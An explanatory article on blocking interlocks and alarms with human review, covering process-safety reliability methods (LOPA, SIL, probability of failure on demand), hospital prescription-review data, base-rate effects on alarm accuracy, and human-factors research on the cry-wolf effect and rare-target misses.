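# Blocking interlocks and alarms with human review in high-stakes automated decisions

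## What are a blocking interlock and an alarm with human review?

A blocking interlock and an alarm with human review are two ways to guard a process against a dangerous or mistaken action. An interlock automatically prevents the action whenever a set condition holds. An alarm signals that something is wrong, and a person then has a limited time to respond. Engineers have used both for decades in chemical plants and on railways. Both are also used in software that makes screening decisions, which sort large numbers of prescriptions, payments, job applications or benefit claims into those to let through, refuse or have someone examine further.

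Prescription checks at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai show the difference. Software compares each outpatient prescription with a set of rules before it goes on to pricing and dispensing. If a dose breaks a rule at the hospital's "mandatory" level, the software will not issue the prescription until the doctor changes it. If the rule is at the "warning" level, the doctor sees an alert and can either revise the prescription or write down a reason for leaving it unchanged.

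Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, reported how many of the 123,914 prescriptions that the software flagged in 2024 were never issued. The share was 96.9% at the mandatory level, 54.2% at the warning level, and 1.0% at the "reminder" level, which only informs the doctor. These differences do not measure the effect of the control alone. The hospital attached different levels to different rules, so the kind of error varied along with the kind of control. It is also unclear why 106 of the 3,427 mandatory cases were issued, when the written procedure lets none through unrevised. The block may have failed in those cases, or the number may reflect how the database recorded revised prescriptions.

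### Interlocks and alarms in process safety

The most exact vocabulary for these controls comes from the process industries, such as chemicals, oil and gas. Their main standard for automatic protection is the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61511, and its basic unit is the safety instrumented function. *Final element failure alarms* (Kemble, 2022) describes this as an automatic system that detects the possible start of a hazardous event and switches one or more devices to put the process into a safe state. In a safe state, the hazard cannot cause harm, as when a tank's inlet valve is shut. The first edition of the standard (IEC, 2003) uses "logic solver" for the part that turns measurements into a command and "final element" for the part that carries out the physical action, such as the valve. The later edition, published with an amendment (IEC, 2017), has requirements that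 cover the whole path from sensor to final element.

Plant engineers also distinguish trips from interlocks. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains the difference in *Control systems*, part of its guidance for major-hazard sites. A trip returns equipment to a safe state after a measurement has passed a set point, while an interlock stops an operator or a control system from taking an action that might start the hazard. An interlock resets itself once the condition clears, which a trip normally should not do. "Interlock" is also used to cover both, but a block on a prescription is an interlock even in the narrow sense, because it stops an action before anyone has completed it.

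The governing standards for alarms, the American ISA-18.2 and its international counterpart IEC 62682, define an alarm as an audible or visible signal to the operator of a malfunction, a process deviation or an abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". *Alarm Management*, by the safety consultancy exida, explains what each phrase excludes. A limit that only writes to a log is not an alarm, and neither is a message meant for a manager or a light showing that a pump has stopped as planned. If the operator does not need to respond promptly, the condition should not be an alarm. HSE agrees and suggests logging matters that do not deserve the operator's attention.

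Kemble explains that "timely" requires a defined response that the operator can complete, and that takes effect, before the hazard arrives. He gives the example of an alarm that reports the failure of a trip. By the time it sounds, the trip has already used up part of the interval between the first sign of trouble and the accident. If the remaining time is too short for any realistic action, the alarm serves no useful purpose.

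The Shanghai reminders are not alarms by this test, because the doctor does not have to do anything about them. The prescription went out in 99% of cases. The reminders made up 52,146, or 42%, of the hospital's flags in 2024.

By this definition, the person who responds to an alarm is part of the control. In HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, an alarm that a site relies on to prevent a major accident consists of a sensor, an annunciator (the horn or light), the operator's response and the equipment the operator then uses. IEC 61511 also allows a human operator to be part of a safety instrumented system. The reliability of the whole therefore depends on the chance that the operator fails to act, as well as the chance that the sensor fails.

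### The control chain

Both controls have the same six links: a detector, a threshold, an action, a default on timeout, an override and a record.

The detector examines the case and produces the flag. In a plant it is a sensor with some logic behind it; in the hospital it is a comparison of the prescription with the rules. The same kind of detector can serve either an interlock or an alarm. BSI's *BS EN 62682* (2015), the British edition of the alarm standard, states that a plant's ordinary control system and its safety system both use measurements and logic to generate alarms. HSE asks that protective systems be sufficiently independent of the control system, so a trip may well have its own sensor, but that sensor will be of the same sort and do the same sort of work.

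The threshold sets how far a case must depart from normal before the detector flags it. A plant may set an alarm at one level in a tank and a trip at a higher one, so that the operator gets the first chance to respond. In Kemble's account, the trip takes effect when the operator's attempts to contain the situation have failed. In screening software the threshold may be a score or, as in Shanghai, a written rule, and changing it can greatly change the number of flags. In April 2024 the hospital's pharmacists revised the dosage rule for a nasal spray, mometasone furoate, in children aged 3 to 11. The software had been flagging two to four wrong doses of the spray a month, and in May it flagged 3,022.

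An interlock and an alarm can be identical up to this point, but they act on the flag differently. An interlock sends it to a final element, which may be a valve or, in software, a disabled "issue" command. An alarm sends it to a reviewer, who decides what happens to the case. In the Shanghai warning, the first reviewer is the doctor who wrote the prescription, so the person judging the possible error may also have made it.

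The default on timeout is what happens if no reviewer answers. An interlock hardly needs one, because the block stays until something releases it. Engineers apply the same idea to breakdowns, and HSE recommends actuators that move to the tripped position when they lose power or signal. The designer of an alarm has to choose between a fail-open design, which releases the case when time runs out, and a fail-closed design, which holds it. The software in Shanghai is fail-open when a pharmacist is online. It sends a prescription with a written reason to that pharmacist and issues it if 30 seconds pass without an answer. Of the 1,384 prescriptions that took this route in 2024, 295 timed out.

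An override releases one stopped case, whereas a bypass disables the control for every case while it lasts, as when a technician disconnects a trip to test a sensor. HSE expects a site to have procedures for authorising, securing, recording, monitoring and reviewing overrides. Dismissing a software alert is also an override, although the user usually authorises it alone.

The last step in the chain is the record. HSE asks that protective systems indicate both that a demand occurred and that the necessary action followed. In the hospital, the record includes the doctor's written reason, but that reason may go unread. Doctors documented reasons for 25,844 flagged prescriptions that year, many times the number that reached a pharmacist, because a written reason was enough when no pharmacist was online.

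### From passive notice to absolute block

The two controls differ only in the action and the steps after it, so designers can build many forms between them by varying what the user has to do and who can release the case. The best-known names for these forms come from hospital software. Feldman, Buchalter and Hayes (2018), in *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, describe a soft stop as an alert that usually requires only an acknowledgement before the user can go on. A hard stop either prevents the user from going on or requires a significant step first, such as consulting a pharmacist or a medical specialist.

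A county-level hospital in Yuyao, in eastern China, uses four levels of control for antibiotic prescriptions, numbered 1, 3, 5 and 8 (Pan, Lu and Yan, 2026, *Evaluation of the effect of refined management of prospective prescription review rules*). Level 1 adds an entry to the pharmacists' log without notifying the doctor. Level 3 shows the doctor a pop-up but doesn't hold the prescription. At level 5, the software intercepts the prescription, and the doctor must justify it for a pharmacist to review. Level 8 blocks drugs that the package insert or regulations rule out, and the doctor cannot appeal.

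| Form | What the user must do | Who can release the flagged case | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive notice | Nothing | No release needed | Shanghai "reminder"; Yuyao level 3 |
| Soft stop | Acknowledge the alert | The user alone | The basic alert in Feldman and colleagues |
| Soft stop with a written reason | Revise, or give a reason | The user alone, on the record | Shanghai "warning" with no pharmacist online |
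| Hard stop released by a third party | Revise, or convince someone else | A pharmacist or specialist | Closest match: Yuyao level 5 |
| Absolute block | Revise | Nobody | Yuyao level 8; Shanghai "mandatory" |

The rows of the table down to the written reason are alarms, because a user who is sure of being right can always proceed. The rows from the third party down are interlocks, which can stop even a user who is sure. Even the absolute block stops only one version of a prescription, and the doctor is free to write another.

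How to classify a real control depends more on its details than on its label. The Shanghai warning with a pharmacist online is a soft stop, even though the pharmacist can refuse the prescription. The prescription goes through if the pharmacist doesn't respond, and a doctor who disagrees with a refusal can overrule it by documenting a reason. Pharmacists disapproved 220 prescriptions in 2024. Doctors rejected 60 of those decisions, and 58 of those 60 prescriptions went out.

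### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

Any detector makes two kinds of mistake. A miss is a bad case that it does not flag, and a false alarm is a good case that it does. Engineers call a false alarm that sets off an interlock a spurious trip. Misses are harder to count because they leave no entry in the record. The nasal spray case is a rare one where they can be inferred. If the revised rule is correct, and doctors had been prescribing much as before, the old rule had probably been missing thousands of wrong doses.

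Whether a flag counts as false depends on how a bad case is defined. Clinicians who took part in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* complained that some alerts were too sensitive and that others were technically accurate but irrelevant to the patient. An auditor of the rules would count a technically accurate but irrelevant alert as a success, while the doctor counts it as a false alarm.

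The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly bad, and the positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are truly bad. The positive predictive value depends on both the detector and the base rate, so even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when bad cases are rare.

Neither figure is available for the Shanghai hospital. The software flagged 4.84% of prescriptions, and Tang and colleagues count all of these as irrational without an independent check. There is some reason to doubt that all of them were. The software flagged 40,674 prescriptions because the drug did not suit the recorded diagnosis, and 39,981 of those went out anyway. These counts are consistent with doctors ignoring good advice on a large scale, or with the rule wrongly flagging appropriate prescriptions.

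### Blocking a release and blocking a refusal

The examples so far all block a release. The control holds back something harmful, such as a wrong dose or a fraudulent payment, on the assumption that holding it is safe. The vocabulary of process safety reflects the same assumption. IEC lists "spurious trip failure" as another name for a *safe* failure, one that cannot leave the protection in a dangerous condition. A plant that shuts down unnecessarily loses production, but a patient whose correct prescription is held goes without the drug, which may itself be dangerous.

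Screening software can also do harm by refusing. An employer's program may reject a suitable applicant, or a benefits agency's program may turn down a valid claim. The control for this hazard is a block on refusal, which lets the software approve or flag a case but requires a person to reject it. Some legal rules on automated decisions have this purpose. Like the mandatory level in Shanghai, a block on refusal is an interlock because it acts automatically and the software cannot bypass it, even though it sends the case to a reviewer.

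The two blocks guard against different mistakes by the same detector, such as a program that looks for fraudulent claims. A block on release stops flagged fraudulent claims from being paid, but it also withholds money from honest claimants flagged by mistake. A block on refusal protects those honest claimants from a final rejection, but doesn't stop their money from being held. An agency can use both blocks at once, so that the program can neither pay nor reject a flagged claim, and every flagged claim waits for a reviewer. While the claim is pending, a new claimant receives nothing, much as if the agency had refused it, but someone already receiving the benefit may go on being paid. If no reviewer comes, a fail-open default pays the claim and the agency carries the risk of fraud, while a fail-closed default leaves the claimant without the money.

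## How reliable is each, in the terms safety engineers use?

Safety engineers rate a protection by its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it does not work when the hazard arises. They usually give an alarm with a human response a PFD of 0.1, or one failure in ten demands. Interlocks range from just under 0.1 to below 0.0001, depending on their design and how often they are tested, so an interlock is nearly always rated as more reliable than an alarm. But this scale comes from industrial plants, where the detector is a level sensor or pressure gauge that seldom fails. An interlock loses much of its advantage when it relies on a statistical detector that misses a tenth of bad cases.

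### Layer of protection analysis

Chemical companies developed layer of protection analysis (LOPA) in the 1990s to judge whether a plant has enough protection against a particular accident. Two of its originators wrote most of the first LOPA textbook, published in 2001. Their recent review with a colleague, *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026), describes the method's result as an order-of-magnitude estimate of risk.

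The analyst starts with a single scenario that links one cause to one consequence, such as a stuck valve that makes a tank overflow. The analyst then estimates how many times a year the cause will occur, which is called the initiating event frequency. For operators' mistakes, Rajeshkumar M.'s trade article *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety* (2026) lists typical values of 0.01 a year for a simple task with a good procedure, 0.1 for a moderately complex task and 0.3 to 1 for a complex or stressful one.

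The analyst then lists the independent protection layers. Each must be able to stop the accident alone, and must share no failure with the cause or with the other layers. Every layer has a PFD, and the analyst multiplies:

accident frequency = initiating event frequency × PFD of layer 1 × PFD of layer 2 × …

The first term is a frequency and the rest are probabilities, so the result is in accidents per year. If it is higher than the company tolerates, the same equation gives the PFD an extra layer would need. In Rajeshkumar M.'s example, an operator closes the wrong valve 0.1 times a year, an alarm has a PFD of 0.1, and the company tolerates 0.001 accidents a year. An added automatic trip therefore needs a PFD of 0.001 / (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.1.

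### Integrity levels and the test interval

The standards sort automatic protections into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Alizadeh and Sriramula, in *Impact of Common Cause Failure on Reliability Performance*, give the bands for protections needed no more than about once a year. The last column shows the risk reduction factor, which is the inverse of the probability of failure on demand (PFD). A protection with a PFD of 0.01 lets through one hazard in a hundred, so it reduces the risk by a factor of 100.

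| Level | PFD | Factor by which it reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to just under 0.1 | More than 10, up to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to just under 0.01 | More than 100, up to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to just under 0.001 | More than 1,000, up to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to just under 0.0001 | More than 10,000, up to 100,000 |

A PFD of 0.1, the usual figure for an alarm, falls just outside the lowest band.

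The PFD of an interlock depends mostly on hidden faults. A valve can seize while it stands open, and nobody will know until the day it has to close. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure: it stops the protection from acting, and no self-check reveals it. Only a demand or a deliberate test will. For a single channel (one sensor, one logic solver and one final element, with no spares), Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, gives the usual approximation:

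PFD ≈ (dangerous undetected failure rate × test interval) / 2

The division by two comes from averaging. The chance of a hidden fault is close to zero just after a test and grows almost in a straight line until the next test, when it is roughly the failure rate times the interval, so the average is half of that. A channel that fails dangerously 0.02 times a year, or once in 50 years, has a PFD of 0.01 if technicians test it every year. Testing every three months would lower the PFD to 0.0025 with the same hardware.

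The channel's PFD is roughly the sum of the PFDs of its sensor, logic and final element, so an excellent logic solver cannot make up for a poor valve. Bridges and colleagues object that the standards' calculation covers only the instruments and omits human errors, such as miscalibrating several sensors in the same way or leaving the interlock disabled. They argue that a function engineers have rated SIL 3 may perform at SIL 1 when these errors are included.

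The formula also needs care when demands are more than twice as frequent as tests, the threshold Bridges and colleagues use. Their example is a layer with a PFD of 0.01, a yearly test and ten demands a year. Multiplying the PFD by the demand rate predicts 0.1 accidents a year, but the correct figure is 0.02, the rate at which the layer breaks. In a plant, each breakdown leads to only one accident, at the next demand, because that accident exposes the fault.

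PFD counts only failures to act, so an interlock that needlessly shuts the plant down every week could still qualify for SIL 3. PFD therefore doesn't measure the main advantage of an alarm, which is that a person can recognise a false alarm and avoid an unnecessary shutdown. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations* (Bridges, 2017) gives this as the reason for using a person at all. Shutdowns also carry risk, because accidents can happen during the restart.

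### Why an alarm usually counts as 0.1

Part of the reason is a limit in IEC 61511. According to Chambers, who worked at HSE's laboratory, the standard requires the risk reduction factor claimed for the ordinary control system to be less than 10 when that system serves as a protection layer. British guidance counts the operator's actions as part of the system, so an alarm that runs through it has the same limit.

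Bridges cites 1983 figures for nuclear control rooms, which suggest that an operator has a 90% chance of diagnosing a problem correctly with at least 10 minutes, and a 99% chance with 40 minutes. These figures cover only diagnosis; the operator must also notice the alarm first and take the right action afterwards.

Claiming a PFD below 0.1 for an operator's response to an alarm is possible but demanding. For such a claim, Kosmowski (2015), in *Designing issues of the alarm system in context of functional safety*, requires the alarm equipment itself to meet SIL 1 and the operator's response to be simple, obvious and always the same. He advises against claiming a PFD below 0.01 for any human action, however simple the task. Stack and Delanoy, two engineers at Dow Chemical, built a tool that tests whether a given alarm deserves a risk reduction factor of 10. Claims of a factor of 100 are outside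 the tool's scope, according to their paper, *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies*.

Specialists disagree about how to classify such a strong alarm. HSE treats an alarm function with a PFD below 0.1 as a safety instrumented system that includes the operator. In *The Use of an Operator as a SIL 1 component* (2023), Derbyshire, a consultant at the certification company DNV, argues that no functional safety standard lets a person replace the sensor, logic or final element, and that the operator may count only as a separate layer. HSE's reading has better support in the text of the standards. IEC 61511 includes a note on how to calculate reliability when a human action is part of the system, which Derbyshire quotes but takes to cover only supporting tasks. The dispute matters little at a PFD of 0.1, because both sides accept an operator as a separate layer if the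 conditions hold.

**Independence** means that no single failure can disable both the alarm and another layer. An operator whose mistake started the problem cannot count as protection against it, because the fatigue, distraction or faulty instructions that caused the mistake may still be present. Bridges and colleagues extend this rule to the whole shift, so a work group may count only once in a scenario. Rajeshkumar M. also states the rule, but in his example the same operator seems to close the wrong valve and respond to the alarm. Without credit for that alarm, the trip would need a PFD of 0.01, a tenth of the value he calculates. According to Chambers, HSE also refuses credit if the operator relies on the control system's own sensor, closes a valve that another layer uses, or has other demands on their time.

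The operator must have enough time to respond. The process safety time is the interval between detection of the deviation and the plant becoming unsafe. Bridges wants the time allowed for the response to be at most half of it. That time must also exceed 5 minutes if the operator can do everything from the control room, and 10 minutes if someone has to go out into the plant, so the process safety time must be more than 10 or 20 minutes respectively.

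The response has to fit within the allowance, and Bridges counts three parts: noticing the deviation, deciding what to do and doing it. He sets the decision at 5 minutes for a simple unit and 10 for a complex one. Suppose a complex unit becomes unsafe 40 minutes after the deviation. The operator then has at most 20 minutes. If the alarm sounds within one minute, the decision takes 10 and the work takes six, the total is 17 minutes and the layer is valid. If the operator would find the problem only on an inspection round every four hours, the layer is not valid, however skilled the operator is. Bridges also excludes any alarm that requires the operator to diagnose a new kind of fault.

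The site needs a written response guide for each alarm, stating the immediate action, how to tell whether the alarm is real, and how to find and fix the cause. Many companies build these guides into the control screens so that the operator can open them with a click.

**Drills.** A site that claims a PFD of 0.1 is claiming that its operators respond correctly and in time at least nine times out of ten, and Bridges wants the site to prove it. Drilling each of 20 operators once a year on each of 130 such alarms takes 2,600 drills. At ten minutes each, that is about 1% of the operators' working time. If the alarms are similar, a random sample of 131 drills would be enough, and eight failures would disprove the claim. Real emergencies are more stressful than drills, so Bridges suggests doubling the observed error rate, in which case four failures would disprove it.

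Sites in Malaysia, Canada and the United States tried such drills. A supervisor handed a randomly chosen operator a card describing an alarm and timed the response, and every operator passed. This is encouraging but incomplete evidence for the 0.1, because drills that replace the alarm with a card cannot measure how often operators fail to notice an alarm. Most companies have no such programme, according to Bridges and colleagues, so the 0.1 in many analyses is an unchecked assumption.

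Few reviewers of screening decisions would meet these conditions. In the Shanghai hospital, the doctor who wrote a flagged prescription is the first to review it, so that review isn't independent. An online pharmacist then has 30 seconds to respond. Minimum response times meant for chemical plants don't necessarily apply to reading a prescription, but 21% of the prescriptions sent to a pharmacist timed out unanswered. If wrong prescriptions timed out as often as the others, the pharmacist's PFD was above 0.2 even without errors of judgement.

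### Estimating human error

When engineers need more than a rule of thumb to justify the figure of 0.1, they use human reliability analysis. Its methods estimate a human error probability, which LOPA treats as the operator's equivalent of a PFD.

THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, dates from 1983 and is the oldest of the common methods. The analyst breaks a task into small steps and uses a table to look up the probability of each possible slip, such as choosing the wrong control from a panel. HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, uses failure probabilities for whole types of task. *Human reliability analysis*, a briefing note from the oil and gas industry group HPOG, gives the example of a complex task that needs a high level of comprehension and skill, which has an average failure probability of 0.16. Time pressure can multiply that by up to 11, giving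 1.76, which the analyst treats as certain failure.

*The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* (Gertman, 2005), prepared for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, separates failures of diagnosis from failures of action. The analyst adjusts a base probability of error for conditions such as stress, training and the quality of the procedures, and for dependence between one error and the next.

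Bridges adapts SPAR-H to alarms. In his example, the base error probability is 0.0008 for an action that someone performs several times a day. Slight fatigue doubles it, and the lack of a standard for spoken communication triples it. The largest factor is lack of practice, which adds a multiplier of 16.5 for operators who carry out the response only twice a year. The result is 0.079, which he rounds to 0.1. By his formula for practice, one repetition a year instead of two would raise the error probability to about 0.13, too high for any credit.

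These numbers look more precise than they are. HSE warns that HEART needs expert users and is prone to user error. Chambers says that analysts often calculate the operator's reliability and forget the equipment the operator depends on. He also worries that searching for a number distracts from ways to prevent the error.

### A worked example

Suppose a hazard arises once every ten years, an alarm with an operator has a PFD of 0.1, and an interlock has a PFD of 0.01, the lowest in the SIL 1 range. These values are illustrative but ordinary for a plant.

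| Protection | PFD | Accidents per year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.1 | 10 years |
| Alarm alone | 0.1 | 0.01 | 100 years |
| Interlock alone | 0.01 | 0.001 | 1,000 years |
| Both, independent | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 10,000 years |
| Both, with a shared sensor | 0.0055 | 0.00055 | About 1,800 years |

In the last row, each control is as reliable as before when taken alone, but both now depend on one sensor with a PFD of 0.005. If the sensor fails, the operator hears nothing and the interlock does nothing. If it works, the rest of the alarm layer still fails with a probability of about 0.0955 and the rest of the interlock with a probability of about 0.0050. The joint PFD is therefore:

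0.005 + (0.995 × 0.0955 × 0.0050) ≈ 0.0055

The accident is five and a half times as likely as it would be if the interlock and alarm failed independently, and the sensor they share causes about nine-tenths of the cases where both fail. An independent alarm would have cut accidents tenfold, but because this one shares the interlock's sensor, it cuts them by slightly less than half.

A second sensor helps only to the extent that the two fail independently. Two identical sensors may corrode in the same fluid, or the same technician may set both incorrectly. Alizadeh and Sriramula study these common cause failures because such failures undermine protections built from duplicate parts. When protection layers depend on each other, Bridges and colleagues rule out layer of protection analysis (LOPA) and require a fault tree or an event tree, which trace combinations of failures.

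The intervals are also only rough estimates. According to Bridges and colleagues, each input is usually uncertain by a factor of 10 either way. The errors are unlikely to cancel out, because the same management maintains all the layers, well or badly. They cite nuclear power, where licensing studies predicted one core meltdown per million reactor-years. By their count there have been eight in about 9,000 reactor-years, or five if only published cases are included. Either figure is hundreds of times the predicted rate. They consider any calculated frequency below 0.0001 a year meaningless, and the result for the two independent layers in the table is in that range. They have more confidence in comparisons between alternatives, and the tenfold gap between the alarm and the interlock is a comparison of that kind.

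### When the detector is statistical

In a screening system, a block and an alarm normally depend on the same detector, which is usually far less reliable than a plant's sensor. Suppose a fraud detector misses 10% of bad cases. For simplicity, assume the earlier figures apply only to the bad cases it flags, so the block fails to hold 1% of them and the reviewer wrongly releases 10%.

The block fails in 10.9% of bad cases (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.109), and the alarm fails in 19% (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.19). The alarm now fails less than twice as often as the block, down from ten times as often.

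| Bad cases the detector misses | Alarm fails in | Block fails in | Advantage of the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% | 10 times |
| 1% | 10.9% | 2.0% | 5.5 times |
| 10% | 19% | 10.9% | 1.7 times |
| 30% | 37% | 30.7% | 1.2 times |

Replacing the alarm with the block removes human error but not the detector's misses. If the detector misses 10% of bad cases, the change reduces the number that get through from 190 to 109 out of 1,000, and 100 of those 109 were never flagged. Using the block and the reviewer together would bring the total down only to about 101. A plant operator may notice a rising tank level without an alarm, but a reviewer who sees only flagged cases cannot catch the ones the detector misses. By the standard of the process industries, no block on this detector could reach even SIL 1, because its PFD could never fall below 0.1.

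These inputs are illustrative, and the result is sensitive to the reviewer's error rate. If the reviewer released 30% of the correctly flagged bad cases instead of 10%, the alarm would fail in 37% of bad cases, more than three times as often as the block.

A more basic difficulty is that the standard formulas apply to random hardware failure, but a classifier's misses are systematic. A valve of a given type may seize at any moment, whatever the next demand looks like, and testing and repairing it makes it work again. A fixed program that passes one kind of fraudulent claim will generally pass the next claim of the same kind, and it has no broken part to replace. The old nasal spray rule in Shanghai is a likely example, because testing the software more often against that rule would have found no fault.

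A miss rate of 10% is therefore an average over a particular mix of cases. The detector may catch nearly all of one type of fraud and almost none of another, and the average rises if the second type becomes more common, as it may once fraudsters learn what gets through. The correction for frequent demands does not carry over either. In a plant, an accident exposes the broken layer and someone repairs it, but a missed claim looks like any other paid claim, so the misses continue as new cases arrive. A second classifier helps only if it misses different cases. Two independent classifiers that each miss 10% would together miss 1%, but two trained on the same past cases may well miss the same frauds, and their joint miss rate could then stay close to 10%.

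## How do people respond to alarms?

People tend to act on an alarm about as often as they have found it to be true. When bad cases are rare, most alarms are false, so people learn to ignore them, including the few that are true. Their probability of failure on demand (PFD) can then be far higher than the 0.1 usually assumed.

### Why most flags are false

The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged cases that are truly bad, depends on the base rate (b), the share of bad cases that the detector flags (s) and the share of good cases that it flags (f):

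PPV = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose a detector checks one million payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. It flags 90% of the fraudulent payments (900) and 2% of the 999,000 honest ones (19,980). Its PPV is therefore 900 out of 20,880, or 4.3%.

A reviewer would have to examine about 23 flagged payments to find each fraud. One who released every flagged payment without looking would be right 95.7% of the time but stop no fraud.

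The detector in this example is good. Most of its flags are false only because honest payments outnumber fraudulent ones by 999 to 1. The next table shows the same detector at different base rates.

| Base rate | True flags per million | False flags per million | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 90,000 | 18,000 | 83% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 19,800 | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 19,980 | 4.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 19,998 | 0.4% |

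The number of false flags hardly changes from row to row, while the number of true flags falls tenfold each time. A developer who tested this detector on a sample in which half the payments were fraudulent would measure a PPV of 98%, which would be almost no help in predicting how the detector would perform in use.

Moving the threshold changes s and f together. The figures below are for a hypothetical detector that scores each payment. The scores of honest and fraudulent payments form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, and the base rate is again 1 in 1,000.

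| Share of honest payments flagged | Share of fraudulent payments flagged | Flags per million | PPV | Frauds missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% | 100,880 | 1.0% | 20 |
| 2% | 90% | 20,880 | 4.3% | 100 |
| 0.5% | 78% | 5,775 | 13.5% | 220 |
| 0.1% | 60% | 1,599 | 37.5% | 400 |

A stricter threshold makes each flag more believable but lets more fraud through. Even the strictest setting here, which misses 40% of the fraud, produces more false flags than true ones. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) describes this as a common problem, even with very sensitive detectors and very strict thresholds.

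Medication alerts had positive predictive values (PPVs) from 8% to 83%, mostly between 20% and 40%, in a 2018 review by Carli cited in *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a rapid review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. The best results came from software that took account of the patient's other illnesses or laboratory results. Such extra information can improve the PPV without moving the threshold, because it separates good cases from bad ones more clearly.

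### The cry-wolf effect

After a false alarm, people react less strongly to the next warning. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. Its best-known treatment is Shlomo Breznitz's 1984 book *Cry Wolf*, which describes it as a loss of credibility.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, measured how often 138 students responded to alarms that were sometimes false. The students worked on a demanding hand-and-eye task while aircraft cockpit alarms sounded and coloured warnings appeared. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% or so answered either all of the alarms or none.

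Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 25% of alarms are true, a person who answers a random 25% of them makes the right choice 62.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75), compared with 75% for ignoring them all. Matching also leaves three-quarters of the true alarms unanswered, equivalent to a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.75.

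If a reviewer in the payments example behaved the same way, they would examine a random 4.3% of the flags, matching the PPV, and find only about 39 of the 900 flagged frauds. This extrapolates well below the reliabilities that Bliss and colleagues tested. Their students also had another task to do, so a fraud reviewer whose whole job is to examine flags may behave differently. A doctor who gets an alert while writing a prescription is in much the same position as the students.

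False alarms can also delay people's responses, and in a plant a slow response may be as bad as none. Getty and colleagues varied the PPV of a warning in the laboratory and found that people reacted more slowly when warnings were less often true.

People do not always respond more to more reliable alarms. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, a study of how well people spot road hazards in moving scenes, participants ignored the warnings whether their reliability was high or low. The study also cites driving-simulator experiments in which people complied at similar rates despite different numbers of false alarms. Drivers may have little need for a warning because they can see the road, whereas an operator who depends on an alarm for information has more reason to learn how reliable it is.

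### Compliance and reliance

An alarm also affects behaviour when it is silent. Joachim Meyer, a human factors researcher, distinguished between compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance, which is not checking when it is silent. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* recommends these terms because they describe what people visibly do, whereas "trust" is a state of mind that researchers have to infer.

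*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* shows how to measure both when a screener works with a computer aid:

compliance = bags the screener rejects after a flag / all bags the aid flags

reliance = bags the screener passes without a flag / all bags the aid does not flag

How much people should comply with alarms and rely on their absence depends on the detector. In the payments example, a perfect reviewer would examine every flag but confirm only 4.3%. Of the 979,120 payments the detector leaves unflagged, only 100 are fraudulent, so 99.99% are legitimate. A reviewer could therefore have good reason to doubt nearly every flag and still rely almost completely on the absence of one. People have reason to comply less after false alarms and to rely less after misses.

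*The message matters* reports four experiments in which participants searched mammograms for breast cancer with the help of computer messages. In two experiments, a message appeared only when the computer classified a cancer as present or likely. In the other two, every image had a positive or negative message. Participants reported more nonexistent cancers when the computer wrongly flagged an image, and missed more cancers when it gave no message or a negative one. Both effects were stronger when every image had a message, which suggests that an explicit "all clear" discourages checking more than the absence of a message does.

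How the computer presents its advice can also make a large difference. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants missed 21% of cancers when the computer's cues were presented one way and 32% when they were presented another way, with no significant difference in false alarms.

Baggage screeners and mammogram readers see every image, so they can catch something the computer missed. When a system sends reviewers only the cases it flags, they have to rely on it completely to find the problem cases.

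### Why people miss rare targets

A reviewer who examines every flag may still overlook the few that matter. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to search for target objects in cluttered pictures, somewhat like those that baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues proposed that this low-prevalence effect occurs because people who keep finding nothing start to give up each search sooner.

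Fleck and Mitroff replicated the result in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007) and found an important limit to it. Twenty young adults looked for a tool among toys, clothes, birds and food. Each viewed 1,400 pictures, in blocks where 50%, 10% or 2% contained a tool. Half the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Pictures with a tool | Missed, no corrections allowed | Missed, corrections allowed |
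|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Before corrections, the second group missed about as many tools as the first, including 27% in the condition where tools were rarest. Many of the errors were therefore slips of action, in which people had seen the tool but had already pressed the "absent" key out of habit. Response times fit this explanation, since people answered faster leading up to a miss than leading up to a correct detection, and slowed down right after a miss even though nobody had told them about the error.

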